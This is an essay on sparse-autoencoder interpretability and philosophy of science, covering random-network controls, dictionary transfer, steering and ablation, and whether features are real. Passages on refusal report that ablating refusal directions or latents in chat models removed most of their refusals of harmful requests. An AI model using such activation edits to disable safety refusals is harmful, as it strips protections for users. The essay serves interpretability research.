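A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each label to predict whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

For the largest network, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions of the smallest networks did relatively worse, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one. The randomised versions were also mostly closer to the trained network than to the noise control on reconstruction. Another common measure is how much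 worse the network's predictions get when reconstructions replace its activations, but it is uninformative here because a random network predicts badly anyway.

These results held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much text for some of the networks, and when they changed the dictionary size. The interpretability scores also changed little with the quality of the SAE. An SAE with only four active latents per token, and only twice as many latents as dimensions, reconstructed the activations clearly worse but received similar scores.

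The networks did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but was generally lower in the randomised ones and did not show the same rise. One latent from a step-0 network was active on the word "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, a proofreading service and a driver's documents. A latent from the trained network was active on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of bodies that promote economic development. Only the trained network had latents that were active on a wide range of tokens and still had accurate labels.

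A random network can do this well because it scrambles every input in the same way. If an input is z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z1·(W·d1) + z2·(W·d2) + …. The sparse code (z1, z2, …) stays the same, but the directions change. In experiments with small random networks that included a nonlinear step, Heap and colleagues found signs that such networks can also make their inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open which of these two effects explains the results for Pythia.

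### What a blank can show

Randomised networks can serve as blanks for SAEs. In chemistry, a blank is a sample that contains everything except the substance being measured, and it shows how much of a reading comes from the rest of the procedure. A randomised network keeps the text, the architecture, the SAE and the labelling, but not what the network learned in training. SAEs score about as well on randomised networks as on trained ones, so a high average interpretability score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend randomised networks as a routine comparison, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

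The blank also doesn't show that any particular latent is an artifact. The entropy results suggest that two dictionaries can have the same average score but contain quite different latents. The "papers" latent isn't a false description of the random network either, because that network's activations carry the identity of each token. In the artifact test that keeps the dictionary method and changes the network, a latent for a single word still appears because both networks preserve that word's identity, but a latent for economic development may not.

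Very few latents recurred across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' random copy of GPT-2, so recurrence may distinguish trained from random networks better than labels do.

The noise control keeps the trained network but feeds it random vectors in place of words, so the network no longer does what it learned to do. The near-chance scores show that the labels depend on tokens having consistent embeddings, but they don't show how much a working network adds.

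In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of control. They kept the real activations but constrained the SAE's directions, or the pattern in which its latents are active, to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting properties of the text from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the network's behaviour. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence even that the SAE has learned meaningful directions.

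### Using a dictionary on another network or in another domain

Researchers can also keep a finished dictionary and change the network. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that dictionaries for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well on the chat versions, except on under 1 per cent of activations, which were unusually large. Dictionaries did not transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed more than usual.

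Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the text from that of the network in six pairs of base and chat models. They trained SAEs on the base models with general text. When they switched to chat text but kept the base model, the unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 per cent. As in the refusal experiment, the text made more difference than the fine-tuning.

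Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. From a base-model dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they chose the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful requests. The best combination of these latents had a similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction when they were chosen by their activity in the chat model, and 0.34 when they were chosen by their activity in the base model. Only five latents were in both groups. Removing the combination from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent. Removing the refusal direction had a similar effect.

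This is good evidence that the old dictionary contains directions that matter for refusal. It is weaker evidence that refusal consists of old features, because a similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. A dictionary with far more directions than dimensions might also partly rebuild a direction that fine-tuning created.

Text also matters after training, because researchers use it to choose which latent represents a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to search for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. In a late layer, the best latents were right about 80 per cent of the time on similar questions, compared with about 90 per cent for linear classifiers. Several of these latents also worked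 on equations with a missing variable, but they did badly on yes/no questions about a passage. Combining latents improved the results on SQuAD but not elsewhere.

In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the yes/no questions, the equations and the questions about celebrities, but the search with SQuAD had not selected them. So the poor transfer in that layer came at least partly from the text used in the search rather than from gaps in the dictionary. The linear classifiers' performance also varied across domains and was poor on the celebrity questions, so Gemma may have no single representation of answerability for either method to find.

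## Can intervention show that the network uses a feature?

A latent can closely follow a property of the text even if the network does nothing with that property. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers can change an activation during a computation and see whether the output changes. Hacking thought that scientists' best reason to believe in something they cannot see is that they can manipulate it.

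### Spraying electrons

Hacking held that experimenters create phenomena, and he was also a realist about the entities they use as tools. At Stanford he had seen an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a small superconducting ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. "If you can spray them then they are real", he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, he worried that this case was too simple because it relies only on the electron's charge. He made a stronger argument in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), another chapter of *Representing and Intervening*. There he argued that the electron is no longer hypothetical once physicists understand some of its causal powers well enough to build devices that use electrons to investigate other things.

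The argument supports the belief that the thing manipulated exists, but not everything people say about it. Baird (1988), in *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism*, imagines that computer diskettes store information radioactively and that IBM has told everyone they work magnetically. People who save and retrieve files have good reason to believe that something on the diskette stores them, but they are wrong about what it is. Similarly, someone who steers a network with a latent labelled "deception" could have good reason to believe that they are manipulating something real, but be wrong that it represents deception.

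A common objection is that people can also manipulate things that do not exist, or do not exist as separate things. Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, gives the example of the transistor that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built in 1947, which behaved as though they had injected positively charged particles into the semiconductor. Physicists call these apparent particles holes and can control them as reliably as electrons. But the only charged particles that move freely in the material are electrons, and a hole is a place where one is missing. Gelfert concludes that holes are a collective effect of the electrons and that Hacking's criterion wrongly counts them as entities.

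One can reply that a collective effect is still real. The blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010) endorses a comparison with share prices, which depend entirely on what traders do but few people would call illusions. This is a fair defence of holes, but it doesn't help identify the basic units. Gelfert also reports a relevant objection by Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson. Even if a manipulation shows that something is there, it takes a further inference to conclude that it is one kind of thing "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds".

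Successful steering with the "blue square" latent can't show that the network represents blue squares as a distinct kind, because steering with 2·d3 changes an activation in exactly the same way as steering with 1.2·d1 + 1.6·d2.

### Ablation and steering

To steer a network, researchers add a chosen multiple α of a latent's direction d to the activation, x' = x + αd, and run the later layers on x'. A positive α pushes the activation towards whatever the direction stands for, and a negative one pushes it away.

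Researchers commonly ablate a latent in one of two ways. They can subtract its contribution, which is its value times its direction, and this changes nothing when the latent is at zero. Or they can remove the activation's entire component along that direction, x' = x − (x·d)d, whether or not the latent is active. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), pure "blue", and the "blue square" latent is at zero. Subtracting the latent's contribution leaves (1, 0). Removing its direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has less "blue" and a negative amount of "square". Removing the whole direction can therefore affect other features that overlap with it.

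Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce an effect, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Many demonstrations of latents rely on steering, perhaps because its results are easy to see.

### Eleven directions for refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering identifies a single direction. They collected 11 sets of requests that a chat model might decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information, or a question that treats the model as a human. For each set they computed a separate refusal direction, again as a difference between average activations. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular.

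They then steered three models with each direction on 200 test requests, 100 harmful and 100 benign. They had chosen the requests so that each model refused half of each group without steering. With steering, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of each group, whichever direction they used. The results for Qwen-7B-Chat also show how much steering and ablation can differ.

| Direction learned from | Harmful requests refused after steering | Benign requests refused after steering | Refusals of harmful requests that ablation removed |
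|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Unsafe requests | 93% | 98% | 59.5% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 97% | 100% | 0.9% |

Anyone who had tested only one of these directions, and only by steering, could have concluded that it was the direction the network uses to refuse. Steering would have supported the same conclusion about each of the others.

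Some of the agreement is a ceiling effect, since directions that make a model refuse nearly everything can't differ much in how often it refuses. But Joad and colleagues report a similar rise in both kinds of refusal at lower strengths, though more gradual for some directions. One exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

Different directions can steer equally well if they have the same component along the direction that later layers use. Suppose an activation has three entries and the later layers produce refusal in proportion to the first. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding α times either one raises the first entry by 0.71α and so has the same effect on refusal. If the activation on a harmful request is (1, 0, 0), removing the first direction leaves (0.5, −0.5,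 0), which still has half of the refusal signal. Only removing the shared direction, (1, 0, 0), eliminates the signal.

This fits another result from Joad and colleagues, who computed one more direction from a mixture of all 11 sets, which should bring out whatever the sets have in common. Removing it eliminated 87 per cent of Qwen's refusals of harmful requests, 81 per cent of Gemma's and about 70 per cent of Llama's. The best single direction for Gemma eliminated only 14 per cent. The paper's text describes a stronger effect for the safety direction than its table does, so the individual numbers call for some caution. The pairs of directions that are nearly at right angles also suggest that there may be more to refusal than one shared component.

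Steering distinguished the directions better when the researchers looked at how the models refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI, while the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Counting refusals doesn't show this difference, so what steering can reveal depends partly on what the experimenter measures.

Joad and colleagues also steered with latents. For each set, they averaged the directions of the ten latents most specific to refused requests. Steering with these averages generally increased refusals too, though on Llama one average raised refusals to 98 per cent for benign requests and only 59 per cent for harmful ones. They describe their interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, and do not claim to have shown that refusal ordinarily works through them.

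### Responding to a push

Pushing a network's activation along a direction may change its output even if the network makes no use of that direction on ordinary text. Suppose a network refuses whenever a certain entry of the activation exceeds 50, but on ordinary text this entry never exceeds 3. Adding 100 to the entry produces a refusal every time, even though the entry has never caused one on ordinary text.

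Researchers can avoid this mistake by matching α to the values the latent takes on ordinary text. If the latent is usually between 2 and 8 when active, they can raise it from 0 to 5 in passages where it is inactive and see whether the output changes as they would expect from its label. An effect that appears only at 100 is weak evidence that the network uses the latent that way on ordinary text. Joad and colleagues instead chose strengths that made the models refuse often enough, which is reasonable for studying control but doesn't show what happens at strengths typical of ordinary text.

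Any large enough push may disturb a network, so researchers also need to push equally hard in random directions. Averaging makes this harder to ensure, because similar directions have a longer average than unrelated ones. The average of ten directions of length 1 has a length of about 0.32 if they are all at right angles, but about 0.74 if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Joad and colleagues found that averages of ten random latents had much weaker and less regular effects than averages of refusal latents. We would expect this if the refusal latents matter, but if those latents were similar to each other and the averages weren't rescaled, the random ones might have pushed less than half as hard.

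A random direction is an easy control to beat, because it probably overlaps little with the directions the network uses. A harder control is a latent that is active on similar passages but has a different label. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with a random component edited a network's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones, which is another reason not to treat successful steering as proof that training has found the right directions.

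Even a well-controlled push along a direction shows only what the direction can do. To test whether the network relies on it, researchers have to ablate it on ordinary passages where it is active and compare the damage with that from ablating other active latents of similar size. Gerasimov and colleagues ran an experiment of this general kind and found that unstable latents contribute little. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" also showed which part of the latent's direction mattered.

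An ablation that doesn't change the output is not conclusive either, because the network may have another way to produce it. If two components can each produce the same output, removing either one changes nothing, even though the network normally uses both. Joad and colleagues cite a study that found refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones.

Passing all these tests would show that the network uses something along the direction, but not that the direction is a single unit. For "blue square", a researcher could add 1.2·d1 and 1.6·d2 separately, then add both and compare the effects. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, there is no sign that the network treats the combination specially. If adding both does something that neither does alone, some later computation probably responds to the two together.

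### Removing a suspected artifact and retraining

Ablation can also help determine where a latent comes from. Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some are active on 10 to 50 per cent. Researchers have suspected that these dense latents are artifacts of training, because they are hard to interpret and an SAE is supposed to produce sparse latents.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a top-k SAE on a billion tokens and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries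 of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations. After the researchers removed the dense subspace, the new SAE had virtually no dense latents at either size, while the comparison SAE still had many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the activations, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

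This is a good way to test a suspected artifact, because it changes the object in a specific way and compares the result with that of a similar-sized change elsewhere. But it shows only that something in the activations produces dense latents. An SAE has to reconstruct any part of the activations that varies a lot on most tokens, whether or not later layers use it.

The method also partly determines the form of the latents. Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A quantity that can be positive or negative varies along one line in the activations, but a latent in these SAEs can't be negative, so the encoder splits the line between two latents.

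Sun and colleagues have separate evidence that the network uses some dense latents. In another SAE for the same layer, they looked at latents that lie partly in directions with almost no direct effect on which token Gemma predicts. They set the activation's value along each latent's direction to a constant and measured how much the entropy of Gemma's predictions changed. Entropy is high when Gemma spreads its probability over many tokens. For a few of these latents, the entropy changed far more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers stopped the network from rescaling its activations in response. Gemma therefore seems to use the directions of these few latents, through the rescaling step, to adjust how confident its predictions are. Other latents of the same type had almost no effect.

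Steering raised a different problem for some dense latents in the middle layers, which affect the network's output but cannot be correctly labelled with a fixed topic. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs often moved Gemma's continuation towards the topic that the latent had followed in the same passage. A language model rated 2 to 5 per cent of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same passage, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other passages.

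### What the knockoff test means by "real"

Researchers often choose latents to study by looking for ones associated with a property. When they test many latents, some will seem associated by chance. If they test 32,000 latents that are unrelated to the property, at a 5 per cent significance level, about 1,600 will pass.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy, or knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but provides no further information about the property. A classifier then receives the latents and their knockoffs. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

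A latent unrelated to the property is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with a score of −t or below therefore gives an estimate of how many unrelated ones have a score of t or above. The method chooses the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar set q at 0.1 and examined the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 can have been as far below zero as the selected ones were above it.

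"Real" here means associated with the sentiment of the review, given the other latents. A latent for Arabic script would fail this test however important it was to the network, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's description of the remaining 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee applies to the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and it assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are often exactly zero.

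The test helps to show that a latent's label is accurate, for example that a latent labelled "negative reviews" tracks negative reviews. It is not evidence that the network uses the latent, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association need not imply causal importance. A latent could pass because it is active on the word "terrible", which could happen in a network with random weights.

### Useful latents and reliable labels

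If SAEs find the concepts a network uses, their latents might be a good starting point for detecting those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that use latents with five standard methods that use the activations directly. They used 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, and chose four conditions in which they expected latents to help: few training examples, categories of very unequal size, mislabelled training examples, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

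For the ordinary tasks, they imagined someone who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. With latents among the options, this person chose them in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average result on new examples fell slightly. Latents gave no average improvement when there were few examples or the categories were unequal in size. They also failed to beat a simple linear classifier when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation.

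These results are relevant to practical usefulness, but they are weak evidence about the network. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even the network's true features might give only a small advantage over a classifier trained directly on the activations. A latent might also help with classification because it follows a regularity in the text that the network ignores.

The "living room" latent also shows how a label can be too broad. People usually label a latent from passages that activate it, so they miss similar passages that don't. To find such passages, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and ask it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

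Tian and colleagues examined latents in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and found 1,347 with very good interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages do not seem to explain this. Among passages that failed to activate a latent, people judged 79 per cent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent among passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may not be typical of all latents, because the study had to leave out most of those in the largest dictionaries, including the rare ones.

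Low sensitivity is a problem for the latent and its label, but it doesn't show whether the network has the broader feature. The network may have it, since absorption can make a latent miss cases that the network processes in the same way. The network may also lack it, since passages that look alike to people may differ in ways that affect how the network processes them.

Low sensitivity also makes some ablations misleading. If a latent for harmful requests is active on only half of them, subtracting its contribution changes nothing on the other half, and the network may still refuse those requests. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses the feature. Removing the whole direction would be a better test, provided the researcher checks how much of the damage comes from other features that overlap with it.

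## What is the datum and what is the phenomenon when a network is read with a dictionary?

A researcher who trains an SAE on GPT-2 has text, activations, a dictionary, labels and GPT-2's outputs. Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena does not determine which of these are the data, but the answer affects how we should interpret variation between dictionaries. If latents are phenomena, a latent that does not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed looks like an artifact. We should expect such variation if dictionaries are data, just as we expect photographs of the same object to differ.

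There are at least three ways to assign the roles.

| Data | Phenomena | Example of a phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Single latents | Latent 411 of one SAE |
| Whole dictionaries | Whatever recurs across dictionaries | A direction for Arabic script that most runs find |
| Records of the network's outputs | The network's regular behaviour, which latents may help to explain | A chat model's refusal of harmful requests |

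### Single latents as phenomena

Activations resemble data in that each one depends on a particular passage and researchers infer latents from millions of them, much as physicists inferred neutral currents from photographs. But data also reflect the apparatus that produced them, and activations hardly do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that observations of a neural network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly reproducible. A stored activation is a copy of the network's state, whereas a thermometer reading only approximates the temperature of the lead. Activations vary because the passages differ, so they are more like samples of lead from different mines than repeated readings of one sample.

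Single latents are harder to defend as phenomena. A latent belongs to one trained SAE, so it cannot occur anywhere else, although its direction and the pattern of passages on which it is active can each recur. Gerasimov and colleagues, among others, found that some latents hardly ever return with a new seed. If every latent counted as a phenomenon, researchers would have to claim thousands of discoveries after each training run and withdraw many of them after the next.

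The word "feature" can also mean either a direction in activation space or what that direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, what the information is about. If a direction represents Arabic script, the direction would be the vehicle and Arabic script the content. Evidence about the vehicle may reveal little about the content, and vice versa. Two SAEs can find the same direction while researchers mislabel it both times, or both SAEs can have a latent for Arabic script but with quite different directions.

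### A dictionary as one photograph

A dictionary depends on its seed, size and training text, much as a bubble-chamber photograph depends on the beam, the chamber and the film. Physicists don't expect two such photographs to match, or think that a track in one of them is itself a neutral current. Researchers who treat each dictionary as one item of data can look for what many dictionaries have in common, and they need no special explanation for a latent that appears in only one. This approach fits Bogen and Woodward's account better than counting single latents as phenomena.

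However, each photograph recorded a new collision, while two SAEs that differ only in seed learn from the same activations. They are two analyses of one set of records, like two curves fitted to the same five thermometer readings. If the thermometer always read two degrees too high, both curves would be wrong by the same amount. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that the analysis is stable, but researchers need new text to repeat the measurement.

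Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text for their two embedding models. When they compared the SAEs from two collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions had a match. They also tried principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the activations vary most, but at most 15 per cent of its directions had a match, and usually almost none did. Four of the five collections were parts of a larger whole, so some pairs overlapped, which probably raised the agreement. Even so, the comparison suggests that similar text is not enough on its own to make a method find matching directions.

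A dictionary is also much more processed than a photograph. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in the 1960s that scientists compare a theory with a model of the data, rather than directly with their records. This model is a corrected and simplified version of the records, in a form that can be compared with the theory. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, software discards most collisions as they happen. Physicists then use simulations to estimate how many particles the detector missed, and fit a curve to the remaining data. Such processing often makes the result more reliable because it corrects for known faults in the detector, so heavy processing is not in itself an objection to dictionaries.

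A dictionary fits the idea of a data model well. An SAE summarises hundreds of millions of activations with several thousand directions and leaves a remainder, which researchers treat as error. The summary also depends on theory, since anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are linear and rarely active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this example to show that explanations are theory-laden. Choosing the top-k design adds the assumption that a feature is rarely important when it is only weakly active.

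Physicists deal with such assumptions by repeating the analysis with other reasonable models and settings, then reporting how much the result varies as a systematic uncertainty. SAE researchers could similarly report, for instance, that a direction reappeared with 90 of 95 new seeds but in only three of five dictionary sizes.

Following the philosopher Paul Teller, Brading suggests in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism* that phenomena are generalisations over many data models, one level above the models themselves. A direction that recurs in 90 dictionaries would be such a generalisation. Brading warns that the generalisation is still part of the theory, and that calling it a phenomenon does not show that anything in the world corresponds to it. This problem is serious for dictionaries, since a direction could recur because of the network, the text or the method.

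### Behaviour as the phenomenon

Williams and colleagues begin with what the network does. They draw on philosophical accounts of mechanisms, in which investigators identify a phenomenon to explain and then look for the parts and activities that produce it. For a chat model, the phenomenon might be that it refuses harmful requests, and latents would be candidate parts.

A model's tendency to refuse requests has the characteristics that Bogen and Woodward attribute to phenomena. A single reply is idiosyncratic, since it depends on the exact wording of the request and often on a random choice between likely tokens, but the tendency to refuse is stable across many wordings. Researchers can detect it without an SAE, either by reading replies or by measuring the probability of words that usually begin a refusal.

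Taking behaviour as the phenomenon doesn't settle whether latents correspond to anything in the network. Something that explains one phenomenon can be a phenomenon itself, like the planet that explains the motion of the star 51 Pegasi. A direction for refusal might likewise explain refusals and have enough independent evidence to count as a phenomenon. So someone can treat behaviour as the thing to explain and still treat dictionaries as data models.

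An explanation of behaviour can also predict a network's outputs correctly while misdescribing how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. This requirement does not decide between the single feature "blue square" and the two features "blue" and "square", because both descriptions give exactly the same activation.

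### Why dictionaries do not average

One could adapt Woodward's formula for the melting point, d_i = f(M, u_i), to SAEs by writing D_i = f(N, s_i, m_i, t_i), where D_i is a dictionary, N is the network, and s_i, m_i and t_i are the seed, the dictionary size and the training text. SAE researchers know the seed, size and text and can change each separately, whereas the experimenter measuring lead's melting point can only hope that the errors cancel.

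The difficulty is that N and D_i are different kinds of thing. A melting point is a temperature, and so is each reading of it. But D_i is a list of directions, while N is a set of weights that need not contain any such list. A true dictionary D* would be the same kind of thing as D_i, but its existence is disputed. Dictionaries depend on the network, but this does not settle the dispute, because a dictionary full of artifacts would depend on it too.

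The mean of several thermometer readings is usually better than a single reading because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the directions of two SAEs may not help in the same way, because there may be no errors to cancel. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Averaging the matched directions and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92), which is the first pair turned by 22.5 degrees. This new pair is one more of the infinitely many pairs that describe the same plane.

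Averaging works even worse across dictionaries of different sizes. The average of "blue" from one dictionary and "blue square" from another is a direction for things that are blue and somewhat square, and neither dictionary contains that direction.

When Gerasimov and colleagues combined dictionaries, they selected the most reproducible latents rather than averaging. When they used the least reproducible latents instead, the reconstruction stayed much worse even after further training, and a random selection gave a result in between. This is good evidence that recurring latents contain most of what an SAE needs. But further training also made some of the most reproducible latents less reproducible, which suggests that a direction can be useful for reconstruction even if it doesn't recur in other runs. Selection therefore can't replace averaging, because it discards the readings that disagree,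 whereas a mean uses them all.

### What could take the place of the melting point?

One candidate is a subspace, such as the plane that both pairs of directions span. Both pairs define the same projection, which keeps the part of an activation lying in the plane and removes the rest. Projections from different SAEs can also be usefully averaged. If one SAE's plane tilts by 10 degrees and another's tilts by 10 degrees the opposite way, the matrix entries that represent the tilt have opposite signs and cancel in the average. The dictionaries then scatter around a common plane.

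Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence that real dictionaries behave like this. They trained a simple classifier to recognise one dictionary's unstable latents from their directions alone, and it worked nearly as well on dictionaries trained with other seeds. Its F1 score was about 0.7 (a perfect classifier scores 1), compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. Unstable latents therefore seem to come from similar regions of activation space each time. But subspaces leave out what people often most want to know. "Blue" and "square" span the same plane whether or not the network treats colour and shape separately.

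A family of related latents preserves more detail. For example, Peng and colleagues' latent for the prefix "a" split and later returned as their SAEs grew. While it was split, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each combined its own direction with a contribution of about 0.35 from a shared "a" direction, so this shared component persisted while the individual latents changed.

Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules" and suggest that larger SAEs separate them into atoms. But they used latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms when working out the contributions. Leask and colleagues had done roughly the reverse with their meta-SAE, breaking a large dictionary's latents into parts that resembled those of a smaller one. Both comparisons are good evidence that the dictionaries are related, but neither can show which dictionary contains the basic units.

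The thing that stays the same might also be a causal role. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding when activations represent a property, such as a request's being harmful. A classifier must be able to detect the property from the activations. Removing this information must make the network worse at tasks that depend on it. Researchers must also be able to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, copying the relevant information from a harmful request into the activations for a request about baking bread should make the network more likely to treat the bread request as harmful.

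These criteria do not mention latents, so several methods could identify the same role even if their directions differed. They also require more than a convincing label, but they may not determine which property the activations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes misrepresent a horse as a dog, or it could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and be accurate in both cases. Correlation alone cannot show which description is correct.

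The same question arises if a latent is active on harmful requests and also on harmless ones that sound harmful. Landau and Keren favour theories on which content depends on what a state does for the whole system, including how later parts of the system use it. For a network, this means studying how later layers use the activation and how that use leads to success or failure. A causal role could then be what the dictionaries have in common, but finding a direction that passes an ablation test would not be enough to describe that role correctly.

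### What do training and steering create?

Training an SAE does not change the network. Hall's apparatus acted on the gold, whereas an SAE only receives copies of activations that the network would have produced anyway. It creates a new description of those activations, but no new effect in the network. So if the sparsity penalty alone is responsible for a "blue square" latent, comparing the latent to the Hall voltage can't justify calling it a feature of the network.

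Steering is a better match for Hacking's account because it acts on the network. Adding a large multiple of a direction may produce an activation that no text would produce, and the output may then change in a regular way. The effect would be a created phenomenon if it existed in pure form only under steering. It would still reveal a disposition the network already had, because the weights determine what the later layers do with every possible activation, including those that never occur.

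Finding such a disposition is not very informative in itself, since a network responds in some way to any of infinitely many possible pushes. The Hall coefficient matters partly because it also helps explain how charges move in less controlled conditions. A steering effect would need a similar connection to the network's behavior on ordinary text before it could help explain what the network does without steering.

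There are also cases in between. When researchers replace an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, the later layers work from the reconstruction, and the SAE becomes part of the system under study. The researchers are then observing a property of the combined system, and they have to check whether it also holds for the original network. Miller and colleagues went further by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B around fixed dictionaries. Such training could turn a dictionary feature into a network feature, but only by changing the network.

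### Is there one true list of features?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen things that researchers must posit and discover. They believe that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour. Peng and colleagues similarly compare training larger SAEs to building larger particle accelerators. On such a view, dictionaries vary because the instruments are still immature.

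The best arguments for this position are Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem and the directions that persist across dictionary sizes and training texts. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs for two different networks. Each network has its own activation space, so they could not compare directions and instead compared the texts on which the latents were active. Each SAE had 131,072 latents, and about 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may draw on a common set of features.

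The 11,000 latents are only about 8 per cent of those in each SAE, too few to support this claim. The agreement could also come from the text. People write about milkvetch as a distinct topic, so two networks may separate it from other topics whether or not either uses it as a basic unit.

Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large networks converge on a shared model of reality. They argue that similarity between networks does not show what the networks represent. They also cite later work in which much of the apparent convergence disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common as networks grow. That work shows that agreement between networks needs careful controls, but it does not refute Peng and colleagues, because it compared whole representations rather than latents.

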